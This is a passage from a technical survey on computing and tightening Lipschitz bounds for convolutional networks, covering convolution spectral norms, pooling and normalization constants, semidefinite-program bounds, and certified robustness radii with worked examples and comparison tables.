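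Since the inequality holds at every frequency, the bound does not depend on the image size. It also holds for zero padding, by the larger-circle argument. The bound is exact for 1 by 1 filters and gets looser as filters grow. For random filters with 64 channels in and out, the bound was 1.38 times the exact norm at 2 by 2 and 2.55 times at 7 by 7. It was tighter for the weights of a trained ResNet-18. Singla and Feizi report a factor of at most 1.5 outside the first layer, although their own values reach 1.55.

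Singla and Feizi compute the four norms by power iteration, which may underestimate them. For a 1 by 1 layer of ResNet-18, the bound should equal the norm of 2.05, but *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* obtained 2.03 from their method. Computing the norms by Gram iteration would avoid this error.

### The tensor norm

The weights of a layer form a four-dimensional array, or tensor, indexed by output channel, input channel, row and column. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, avoid flattening it. They define

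$$\|K\|_\sigma=\max\Big|\sum_{c,d,p,q}K_{cdpq}\,a_c\,b_d\,r_p\,s_q\Big|,$$

where $a,b,r,s$ are complex vectors of length 1, and prove that

$$\|K\|_\sigma\le\|W\|_2\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma.$$

The upper bound follows from the Fourier formula. The norm of $P$ at a given frequency is the maximum of the same sum over $a$ and $b$, except that $r$ and $s$ are fixed waves whose entries have absolute value 1. Dividing these waves by their lengths, $\sqrt h$ and $\sqrt w$, turns them into unit vectors, and letting those vary freely can only raise the maximum. The bound holds for either padding and any image size. It is never larger than the bounds from the four unfoldings, because an unfolding merges two or three of the indices and maximizes over a larger set of vectors. With one channel and one dimension the bounds are equal, and the bound for $(-1,2,-1)$ is again 4.24.

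The vectors must be complex even though the weights are real. Grishina and colleagues construct a 2 by 2 layer with two channels whose norm is 8. Complex vectors give 8, and real vectors give only 4, which is too small to be an upper bound on the norm.

To compute $\|K\|_\sigma$, they fix three of the vectors, solve for the fourth, and repeat, solving for a different vector each time. One round takes time proportional to the number of weights. Any choice of vectors gives a value at or below the maximum, so the result is too low if the procedure gets stuck at a local maximum. They recommend several random starts, which make an underestimate less likely but don't rule it out. The inequality is proved for the exact $\|K\|_\sigma$ and is not guaranteed to hold if the computed value is used instead.

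### Gram iteration on each frequency

Gram iteration, which squares the singular values at every step, does give an upper bound whenever one stops, up to rounding. If a matrix has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the estimate after $t$ steps is

$$\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,2^{t+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{t+1}}.$$

After $t$ steps, the ratio of the $i$-th term to the largest is $(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^{2^{t+1}}$, and the exponent doubles at every step. If $\sigma_2/\sigma_1=0.9$, the second term is 0.12% of the first after five steps. In power iteration, the corresponding exponent grows by a fixed amount per step.

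*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* compares the two methods on random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ten steps of Gram iteration took 1.8 milliseconds and gave a result 0.0007% too high. A hundred steps of power iteration took 10 milliseconds and gave results 0.14% too low on average. Some runs of power iteration needed up to 5,000 steps to converge.

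The speed depends on a gap between the two largest singular values. If they are equal, the excess only about halves with each step. For the 2 by 2 identity matrix, the estimates are 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. The 2023 paper states this exception. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* claims quadratic convergence for every matrix, but the identity matrix is a counterexample.

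For a layer with circular padding, one runs the iteration on all the matrices $P^{(u,v)}$ in parallel and keeps the largest estimate. For zero padding, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* works on the filters directly. Multiplying a convolution by its transpose means convolving the filters with their own mirror images, and the sum of absolute values then gives a bound. For example, the absolute values of the kernel $(1,1,-1)$ add up to 3. One step turns it into $(-1,0,3,0,-1)$, whose absolute values add up to 5, so the bound falls to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, the exact norm on circles whose length is a multiple of 4. However, the filters nearly double in width at each step, so a 3 by 3 filter grows to 129 by 129 after six steps.

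The same paper also derives a correction factor for using a circle of the original size, or an even smaller one to save time. The printed factor is too small. Let a 3 by 3 filter apply $(-1,2,-1)$ both vertically and horizontally. On a circular image of 4 by 4 pixels, its norm is $4^2=16$. On 3 by 3 pixels it is 9, and the printed factor for zero Gram steps raises this only to $9\sqrt3\approx15.6$. The mistake is a missing 2 in the step that applies an inequality for trigonometric polynomials. With $t$ Gram steps and filters of width $k$, the factor should be

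$$\Big(\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/2^{t+1}},\qquad\alpha=\frac{2^{t+2}\lfloor k/2\rfloor}{n},$$

provided that $\alpha<1$. For 3 by 3 filters, 224 pixels and four steps, it raises the bound by only 1.1%.

### Accuracy and speed

The table compares the methods on five layers of a trained ResNet-18, all with 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. The exact norms are for circular padding. The reshaped norms are Singla and Feizi's values divided by 3.

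| Channels | Exact | Reshaped kernel | Gram iteration | Tensor norm | Four unfoldings | Toeplitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.00 | 3.11 | 6.00 | 8.56 | 9.33 | 17.59 |
| 128 | 4.39 | 2.28 | 4.39 | 5.46 | 6.78 | 21.93 |
| 256 | 7.68 | 3.66 | 7.68 | 8.25 | 9.17 | 29.19 |
| 512 | 17.60 | 7.30 | 17.60 | 17.95 | 18.37 | 59.04 |
| 512 | 7.48 | 2.75 | 7.48 | 7.52 | 7.60 | 57.33 |

The last column gives a bound that Araujo and colleagues derived in 2021 from the theory of Toeplitz matrices. It covers zero padding and takes well under a millisecond per layer to compute, but it is accurate only for layers with a single input or output channel. With 512 channels it can be more than seven times too high.

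On the same graphics processor, the exact method took 2.8 to 7.5 seconds for each of these layers, the four unfoldings took about 26 milliseconds, and Gram iteration took 1.0 to 1.4 milliseconds. Grishina and colleagues timed the tensor norm separately, while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. An epoch took 141.0 seconds without a regularizer, 143.6 with the tensor norm, 143.7 with the four unfoldings, and 242.5 with the Toeplitz bound. Gram iteration and the exact method ran out of memory.

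That failure may depend on the implementation. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* derives an explicit formula for the gradient, which cuts the memory for regularizing ResNet-18 on 224×224-pixel images from 9.8 to 4.3 gigabytes. An epoch on the much larger ImageNet dataset took 782 seconds with it instead of 746.

For a trained network with a known image size, Gram iteration is the best choice because it is nearly exact and never underestimates the Lipschitz constant. The tensor norm suits training, where memory is limited and a small underestimate does little harm. However, its tighter bound barely improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 74.99% with the tensor norm and 74.91% with the four unfoldings when weight decay was used.

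### Stride

Many layers have a stride $s$ greater than 1, which means that the filter moves $s$ pixels at a time and the layer computes only every $s$-th output in each direction. This is the same as computing all the outputs and discarding the rest. Discarding outputs cannot increase the norm, so every upper bound for stride 1 remains valid, but it may be loose. In the four depthwise layers of MobileNetV2 with stride 2, the bound of Runkel and colleagues was 76% too high on average, compared with 2.8% for stride 1.

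The kernel $(-1,2,-1)$ shows how the norm falls. With stride 2 on a circle of even length, each output is

$$y_j=2x_{2j}-x_{2j-1}-x_{2j+1}.$$

With stride 2, the layer is equivalent to a stride-1 convolution with two input channels, one holding the entries at even positions and the other those at odd positions. The kernel is $(2)$ on the even entries and $(-1,-1)$ on the odd ones. For a wave with phase step $\theta$, the small matrix is the row $(2,\,-1-e^{i\theta})$ up to a phase. Its squared length is $6+2\cos\theta$, which is largest at $\theta=0$, so the norm is $\sqrt8\approx2.83$, compared with 4 at stride 1. With stride 3, the patches no longer overlap, and the layer's norm equals that of the reshaped kernel, $\sqrt6\approx2.45$.

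The same regrouping works for images, where stride $s$ turns each input channel into $s^2$ channels. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) stated that no practical algorithm was known for listing all the singular values at strides above 1. According to Grishina and colleagues, *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) extended the Fourier formula to arbitrary strides.

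Grishina and colleagues apply their tensor bound to the regrouped kernel, which also lowers the factor from $\sqrt{hw}$ to $\sqrt{\lceil h/s\rceil\lceil w/s\rceil}$. For $(-1,2,-1)$ with stride 2, the bound drops from 4.24 to 3.24. The first layer of ResNet-18 has stride 2 and a norm of 8.2. The four unfoldings without regrouping give a bound of 28.9, and the tensor bound with regrouping gives 14.9. On the three 3 by 3 layers with stride 2, the tensor bound is 8% to 13% too high. It is looser when the filter size is not a multiple of the stride, because regrouping then pads the kernel with zeros. For random 5 by 5 filters with stride 4, which need padding to 8 by 8, it is 55% too high.

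## A whole convolutional network

A product bound for a convolutional network needs a constant for every operation, not only the convolutions. Flattening the last image into a vector only rearranges its entries, so it has constant 1. The constants for pooling, batch normalization and residual connections are harder to derive.

### Pooling, normalization and skip connections

Max pooling replaces each small window of a channel with its largest entry. When the input changes, a window's maximum changes by at most the largest change among its entries, and so by at most the Euclidean length of the change inside the window. If the windows don't overlap, adding up the squares of these lengths counts each pixel only once, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1. Scaman and Virmaux, and Gouk and colleagues, both give this constant without restricting the windows.

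That value is too small for overlapping windows. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) states it only for windows as wide as their stride, and mentions AlexNet as a network with wider windows. AlexNet's windows are 3 by 3 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so some pixels lie in four windows. If such a pixel is the largest entry in all four and rises by 1, four outputs rise by 1 and the output moves by $\sqrt4=2$ in the Euclidean norm. No pixel lies in more than four windows, so the Euclidean constant is exactly 2, while the $\ell_\infty$ constant is still 1.

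Average pooling is linear, and its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is $1/k$ over non-overlapping windows of $k$ by $k$ pixels. For 3 by 3 windows with stride 2, regrouping the pixels as for a strided convolution bounds the constant by 5/9, so overlap is much less of a problem here.

Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. At test time they are fixed numbers, which makes the layer affine, and Gouk and colleagues give its constant as

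$$\max_i\frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sigma_i}.$$

A channel that hardly varied in training can make this constant very large. With $\gamma_i=1$ and $\sigma_i=0.01$, it is 100. The preceding convolution often has small weights for that same channel, but a product bound doesn't account for how the two layers offset each other. Suppose a layer multiplies one channel by 10 and another by 0.1, and batch normalization then divides them by 10 and 0.1. Each layer has constant 10, so the product bound is 100, but together the layers leave the input unchanged and have constant 1. Batch normalization should therefore be merged into the preceding convolution before any norms are computed.

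The bound $1+L(\varphi)$ for a residual block $x+\varphi(x)$ can be loose too. With $\varphi(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the block computes $\min(x,0)$, which has constant 1, but the formula gives 2. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so even if every branch had constant 1, the blocks would contribute a factor of $2^{16}=65{,}536$ to the network's bound. Where a block changes the number of channels, the skip path contains a convolution, whose norm replaces the 1 in the formula.

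### A small network by hand

Take a signal of four numbers, circular padding, and zero for all biases, means and offsets. The network adds the input to the output of a convolutional branch, pools the result and sums what is left:

| Step | Constant |
|---|---|
| Convolution with $(-1,2,-1)$ | 4 |
| Batch normalization with $\gamma=1$, $\sigma=2$ | 1/2 |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Residual block made of these three | $1+4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=3$ |
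| Max pooling over entries 1–2 and 3–4 | 1 |
| Dense layer with weights $(1,1)$ | $\sqrt2$ |

The product bound is $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$, but the true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. At the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the branch outputs $(2,0,2,0)$, the block outputs $(3,-1,3,-1)$, and pooling keeps the first and third entries. Near this input the network computes $2x_1-x_2+2x_3-x_4$, whose gradient has length $\sqrt{10}$. No other combination of active units and pooled entries gives a longer gradient.

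With average pooling instead, the product bound drops to 3, but the true constant drops to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The product bound does not reflect that the signal that the convolution amplifies most alternates in sign, so averaging neighbours removes most of it.

### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional and three dense layers and sorts images into 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues computed its layer norms in 2013. *Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks with Applications to MRI Processing* (Balan, 2025) lists them as 20, 10, 7, 7.3 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the dense layers, and multiplies them to get a Lipschitz bound of 5,612,006. This bound guarantees that the logits move by less than 1 only if the change to the image is shorter than about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

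This number leaves out pooling, so despite its size it is not quite a safe bound. AlexNet has three max-pooling layers with overlapping windows, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2. Including them multiplies the product by 8, to about 45 million.

For a differently trained AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip gives a product bound of $3.62\times10^7$. It counts pooling as 1, so it omits the same factor of 8, and its power iteration approaches each norm from below. Greedy SeqLip lowers the figure to $5.45\times10^6$, but this is not a guaranteed bound, because its gradient ascent and truncated singular values can both make the result too small. Scaman and Virmaux call it an approximation and leave open how far the true constant lies below it.

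They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, using strides instead of pooling. The lower bounds are the largest slopes that simulated annealing found:

| Layers | AutoLip | Greedy SeqLip | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

From four layers to ten, the ratio of AutoLip's upper bound to the lower bound grows from 7 to about 42,000. Some of that growth may be because the search for the lower bound worked poorly, as it did on perceptrons.

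### Following the energy

Some convolutional networks output features from every layer, not just the last. The standard example is the scattering network, whose filters are fixed wavelets rather than learned weights. Applying the chain rule along every path from input to output and adding the results counts the same signal many times. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) avoids this by tracking energy, meaning squared Euclidean length.

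Let two inputs differ by energy 1. Write $y_m$ for the energy of the difference that layer $m$ passes on, and $z_m$ for the energy that it sends out as features. Each layer has three energy bounds, which come from the Fourier transforms of its filters: $H_m$ for what it passes on, $O_m$ for what it sends out, and $T_m$ for both together. The squared Lipschitz constant is then at most the solution of a linear program:

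$$\max\ \sum_m z_m\quad\text{with}\quad y_0=1,\quad y_m\le H_my_{m-1},\quad z_m\le O_my_{m-1},\quad y_m+z_m\le T_my_{m-1}.$$

The last constraint makes the difference, because energy that leaves as features cannot also go on to the next layer.

The paper's test network has four layers with $T=(1.433,\,1.433,\,2,\,1)$, $H=(1,1,2,0)$ and $O=(1,1,1,1)$. The total output energy is largest when each layer passes on as much energy as possible. Layers 1 and 2 then each pass on energy 1 and output the remaining 0.433, and the last two layers together output 2. The total is 2.866, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{2.866}\approx1.69$. Without the shared limit $T_m$, the outputs add up to $1+1+1+2=5$, which gives a bound of 2.24. Multiplying the $T_m$ gives 4.107 (the paper prints 4.102) and a bound of 2.03. Balan's 2025 slides use the same filters with smaller energy bounds for the third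 layer, which lowers the program's value to 2.299.

In a scattering network all three energy bounds are 1 in every layer. No layer can add energy, so 1 is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and it is also the exact value. The path-by-path calculation gives $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ for the example in Balan's slides. The earlier paper *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) reports an example where the bound falls from 98.3 to $\sqrt2$.

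For ordinary classifiers the method gains nothing. They output features only at the end, so $z_m=0$ in every earlier layer and the program's solution is the product of the layers' energy bounds. Zou and colleagues applied it to the convolutional parts of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier. The first two columns are lower bounds:

| Network | Largest ratio over a million image pairs | Largest Jacobian norm at 500 images | Product |
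|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0073 | 1.44 | 2,510 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.048 | not computed | $9.67\times10^{12}$ |

AlexNet's figure of 2,510 is much lower than the one from 2013, partly because it leaves out the dense layers and partly because the network takes pixel values from 0 to 255. AlexNet's first convolution has constant 0.26, against 20 in 2013. Rescaling the pixels to run from 0 to 1 would multiply the product by 255, to about 640,000. The published layer constants also seem to ignore the overlap in the two pooling layers between the convolutions. Allowing for that overlap would raise the product to about 10,000 with pixels from 0 to 255.

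The two lower bounds for AlexNet differ by a factor of 200 because one compares pairs of images and the other uses the Jacobian's norm at individual images. Random photographs are far apart, and the network's steepest direction changes from one image to the next. When Zou and colleagues moved away from an image in its steepest direction, the ratio approached the Jacobian's norm only for very small steps. ReLU also shrinks distances. When they removed it, the largest ratio between image pairs rose to 0.091 for AlexNet and 1,100 for GoogLeNet.

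They argue that 1.44 is close to the true constant, because images from a single class gave the same range of values and random noise gave lower ones. These results make it unlikely that the network is much steeper at typical photographs, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the input space, which the Lipschitz constant also covers.

### Convolutions as dynamical systems

LipSDP, the semidefinite program for perceptrons, can treat a convolution as a dense layer, but the matrices soon become too large. A single layer with 64 channels and an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 65,536 outputs. Pauli and colleagues use the fact that a convolution performs the same operation at every position to describe it as a dynamical system that moves across the signal, with a short memory, or state, of what it has already passed.

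The kernel $(1,-1)$ shows how this works. The output at position $i$ is $u_i-u_{i-1}$, so the state $x_i=u_{i-1}$ is all that the system has to remember. Look for numbers $p\ge0$ and $\gamma$ such that, for all $x$ and $u$,

$$p\,x^2+\gamma^2u^2\;\ge\;p\,u^2+(u-x)^2.$$

The new state is $u$, so $p\,u^2$ at one position is $p\,x^2$ at the next. When one adds up the inequality over all positions, these terms cancel, and what remains is that the output's energy is at most $\gamma^2$ times the input's. The inequality holds exactly when

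$$\begin{bmatrix}p-1&1\\1&\gamma^2-p-1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The smallest possible $\gamma$ is 2, attained at $p=2$. This is the best constant that holds for signals of every length, and the Fourier formula gives the same value. The matrix has two rows for any signal length.

An image needs two states, one for each direction of travel. For a layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a ReLU, the matrix has 384 rows regardless of the image size.

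To connect the layers, the method, GLipSDP, looks for a positive definite matrix $X_k$ after each layer. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in that layer's output, it requires

$$\Delta_{k-1}^\top X_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1}\ge\Delta_k^\top X_k\Delta_k,\qquad X_0=\gamma^2I,\quad X_K=I.$$

Chaining these inequalities from input to output shows that $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound. The method represents ReLU with the same slope inequalities as LipSDP, and pooling with its Lipschitz constant. Each residual block has its own inequality, which avoids adding 1 to the branch's constant. For perceptrons, Pauli and colleagues prove that the resulting bound equals LipSDP's.

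For convolutions, GLipSDP gives a looser bound than LipSDP would if LipSDP could run, because GLipSDP has to weight the channels the same way at every pixel and treats the image as part of an infinite pixel grid. In two dimensions, its inequality is also sufficient but not always necessary.

Pauli and colleagues tested the method on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. They trained the networks with weight decay to keep their Lipschitz constants low.

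| Network | Data | Accuracy | Lower bound | GLipSDP | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 97.5% | 3.6 | 12.3 | about 16 |
| 2 convolutional, 2 dense layers | MNIST | 97.2% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| 4 convolutional, 3 dense layers | MNIST | 96.2% | 5.1 | 22.2 (split) | 55.2 |
| 18-layer residual, dense | MNIST | 96.0% | 13.3 | 13.6 | 26.0 |
| 18-layer residual, convolutional | MNIST | 96.5% | 15.3 | 101 | 343 |
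| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 31.1 | 1,273 (split) | 2,057 |

"Split" means the whole network did not fit in memory, so it was bounded in pieces and the results were multiplied. For a LeNet-5 trained on CIFAR-10, GLipSDP gave a bound of 82.2, and the product bound was 109.5.

The bounds are tightest for the dense residual network, whose true constant lies between 13.3 and 13.6. The product bound is almost twice as large. The convolutional residual network has the same depth, but its upper bound is 6.6 times its lower bound. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the split calculation took about seven and a half hours. LipLT, which separates the linear part of each activation from the rest, gave a tighter bound of 787.

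### The gap in large networks

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) chose the two simplest bounds so that they could track them as large models trained. The upper bound is the product bound, and the lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over the training examples.

Both bounds rise during training. In a perceptron with 256 units per hidden layer, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew by a factor of 40 and the upper bound by a factor of 10. A change in the upper bound is therefore a poor guide to how much steeper a network has become on its data. Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy gave similar growth.

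For ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the product bound is already about $10^{27}$ before training starts. A factor of 3.5 per layer over 50 layers gives a number of this size. During training, the gap between the product bound and the lower bound reaches about 40 orders of magnitude. The lower bound uses only 200,000 images because each image requires a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Using all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network once.

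Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much closer to the constant for realistic inputs and their surroundings, which is the one that matters in practice. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 135.8 from the training points and 144.2 from a million points spread over the whole region, while the product bound was 389.1. The slope was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and the training points lay close to them. For the smaller ResNet-18, they blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new images, and the norms rose by less than a factor of 2.

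This is good evidence about images that resemble the data, but weak evidence about the global constant, because a million blends of 1,000 images cover almost none of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Neither bound gives a useful guarantee for ResNet-50, because the upper bound is too large and the lower bound doesn't limit how much the output can change.

As of 2026, the largest conventionally trained convolutional networks with a global bound clearly tighter than the product bound seem to be about the size of those in Pauli and colleagues' table, which have 18 layers with 16 channels on MNIST or six convolutional layers with up to 64 channels on CIFAR-10. The closed formulas derived from LipSDP have bounded much deeper perceptrons, with 5,000 layers of 50 units. For AlexNet, Avant and Morgansen's local bounds improve on the product bound within small regions around an input. For ResNet-50,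 only the product bound is available. Networks whose layers all have constant 1 by design, such as those in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), have a bound of 1 at any size.

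## Certifying predictions against small input changes

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so its prediction changes only when another logit becomes the largest. The margin is the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the margin can shrink for an input change of a given size. Together, the margin and the Lipschitz constant give a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction.

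Let $z(x)$ be the vector of logits, $L$ a Euclidean Lipschitz bound for it and $y$ the predicted class. The lead over another class $j$ is $z_y-z_j=(e_y-e_j)^\top z$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_y-e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$, so an input change $\delta$ reduces the lead by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. If the margin is $m$, every lead starts at $m$ or more, and the prediction cannot change as long as

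$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the top logit falls and another rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this formula. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states it for any $\ell_p$ norm, replacing $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1-1/p}$, which is 1 for $\ell_1$ and 2 for $\ell_\infty$.

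A sharper version bounds each logit difference separately. If $z_y-z_j$ has the Lipschitz bound $L_{yj}$, the certified radius is

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{L_{yj}}.$$

One can take $L_{yj}=\|w_y-w_j\|_2\,L_{\text{sub}}$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are rows of the last weight matrix and $L_{\text{sub}}$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. This value is at most $\sqrt2$ times the product of $L_{\text{sub}}$ and the last layer's spectral norm, so the certified radius is at least as large as the one computed from that looser bound.

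### Why logits and not probabilities

Logistic regression with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$ gives the input $x=(1,0.5)$ a logit of 5. The logit's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is also 5, so the certified radius is 1. The radius has no factor of $\sqrt2$ because the single logit is already the difference between two class scores. This radius is exact, because the point $(0.4,-0.3)$ is at distance 1 from $x$ and has logit 0.

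The probability at $x$ is 0.9933, which is 0.4933 above the threshold of 0.5. Dividing this difference by the probability's Lipschitz constant, 1.25, certifies a radius of only 0.39. A probability can exceed the threshold by at most 0.5, so this method cannot certify a radius above 0.4 for any input, even one a thousand units from the boundary. The method uses the sigmoid's maximum slope over the whole distance, though the sigmoid is nearly flat at $x$.

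Multiplying $w$ by 10 leaves the boundary where it is and increases both the logit and its Lipschitz constant tenfold, so the radius certified from the logit is still 1. But the probability's Lipschitz constant rises to 12.5, and the radius certified from the probability drops to 0.04.

The example also shows what the sharper formula gains. The same model can be a two-class softmax with any two weight vectors that differ by $(3,4)$:

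| Rows of $W$ | Radius from $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ | Radius from the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,2)$ and $(-1.5,-2)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(3,4)$ and $(0,0)$ | 0.71 | 1 |
| $(33,44)$ and $(30,40)$ | 0.05 | 1 |

In the last row, the part that both weight vectors share makes $L$ large, but it has no effect on which logit is ahead.

### Local and global bounds

The first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs came from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They use a local constant for each logit difference, valid in a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, so the certified radius is the smaller of $R$ and the ratio above. One then picks the $R$ that gives the best result:

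$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{\min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{L_{yj}(x,R)},\ R\Big\}.$$

The result is exact for linear classifiers. On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, local bounds gave certificates up to eight times as large as those from the global product bound. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded from this that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the loss comes from. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits had a median certified radius of 0.012. An attack that searches for the nearest misclassified image needed a median change of 0.97, about 80 times as much. They split this gap into three factors, using sampled gradients to estimate the true constants:

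| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Training with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound above the steepest slope found anywhere | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Steepest slope anywhere above the steepest near the input | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Remaining distance to a successful attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In this network, replacing the exact global constant with the exact local one would gain only about 13%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the product bound, which is 40 times too high.

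Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius stays the same, but the cross-entropy loss falls on every correctly classified example. Ordinary training can therefore reduce the loss by enlarging the logits, without moving the decision boundary farther away. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a 56-layer residual network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and reaches zero only 0.07 away. For ResNet-50, whose product bound is about $10^{27}$ even before training, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about $10^{-26}$.

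### Training with the bound

Lipschitz-margin training addresses this problem by including the bound in the loss. The user chooses a target radius $c$. At every training step, the algorithm computes the network's current Lipschitz bound $L$, adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one, and then evaluates the loss. The correct class still has the largest logit after this addition exactly when the certified radius exceeds $c$. Scaling up the logits no longer helps by itself, because the added term grows in proportion.

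On the digit network this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the input change that was typically enough to alter the old network's prediction. The product bound also became much tighter, as the table above shows, because training now discouraged steepness that the network didn't need.

Larger networks were harder to certify. For a 16-layer residual network that classifies photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, and the median certified radius was only 0.029. Under an attack with changes of length 0.5, the network classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 21% for the ordinary network. A modified version with a larger target radius reached a median of 0.08, but its accuracy dropped to 86%.

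Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn the handicap into an additional class, which means "not certified". If $K_i$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of logit $i$ and $j$ is the predicted class, the new class has the logit

$$z_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\big(z_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

This is the highest score that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after an input change of length $\varepsilon$. If the predicted class still scores higher, the prediction is certified at radius $\varepsilon$. No training example is labeled with the extra class, so a standard loss penalizes every example that the network cannot certify. After training, the constants are fixed, so certifying a prediction takes no more computation than making one. The method, called GloRo, certified 63% of the test images of handwritten digits at radius 1.58.

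According to Brau and colleagues, the later EMMA loss adapts the handicap to each image's closest competing class, and the logit annealing loss stops trying to increase margins that are already large enough. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use a loss that directly rewards a larger certified radius, with a separate Lipschitz constant for each logit difference. Their Lipschitz bound, LipLT, equals Combettes and Pesquet's averaged bound for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

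Bounding a network while training it is easier than bounding an arbitrary network afterwards. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, point to recent work that made the product bound tight by penalizing it and using suitable activations. They use $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, for which a layer's constant takes no longer to compute than the layer's output.

### Layers with constant 1

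One can build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, instead of penalizing a large bound. The product bound is then 1 whatever the weights are, and the certified radius is $m/\sqrt2$.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the network may shrink its signals so much that the margins are tiny. If a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5, ten such layers in a row can shrink a signal by a factor of 1,024. An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies $W^\top W=I$, has only singular values of 1 and preserves the length of every vector. A matrix with fewer rows than columns must map some directions to zero, but it can preserve the length of every vector orthogonal to them.

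ReLU adds to the problem by shortening the gradient. If half the units are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all the units, its length falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 after ten layers. The usual replacement, MinMax, sorts the units in pairs and outputs the larger value first. Near almost any input this only reorders the entries, so the gradient keeps its length. The absolute value also preserves the length, since it only flips signs. MinMax can be built from it by rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back.

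Parseval networks (Cisse et al., 2017) keep weight matrices close to orthogonal during training by adding the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone replaces each singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four such steps. But the main loss moves the weights away from orthogonality at every step, so the matrices end up only roughly orthogonal, and a proof must still use their actual norms.

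Most later methods train free parameters $\theta$ and compute a valid layer from them. With $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, the main constructions are:

| Method | Layer |
|---|---|
| Exponential (SOC) | $\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$ |
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ |
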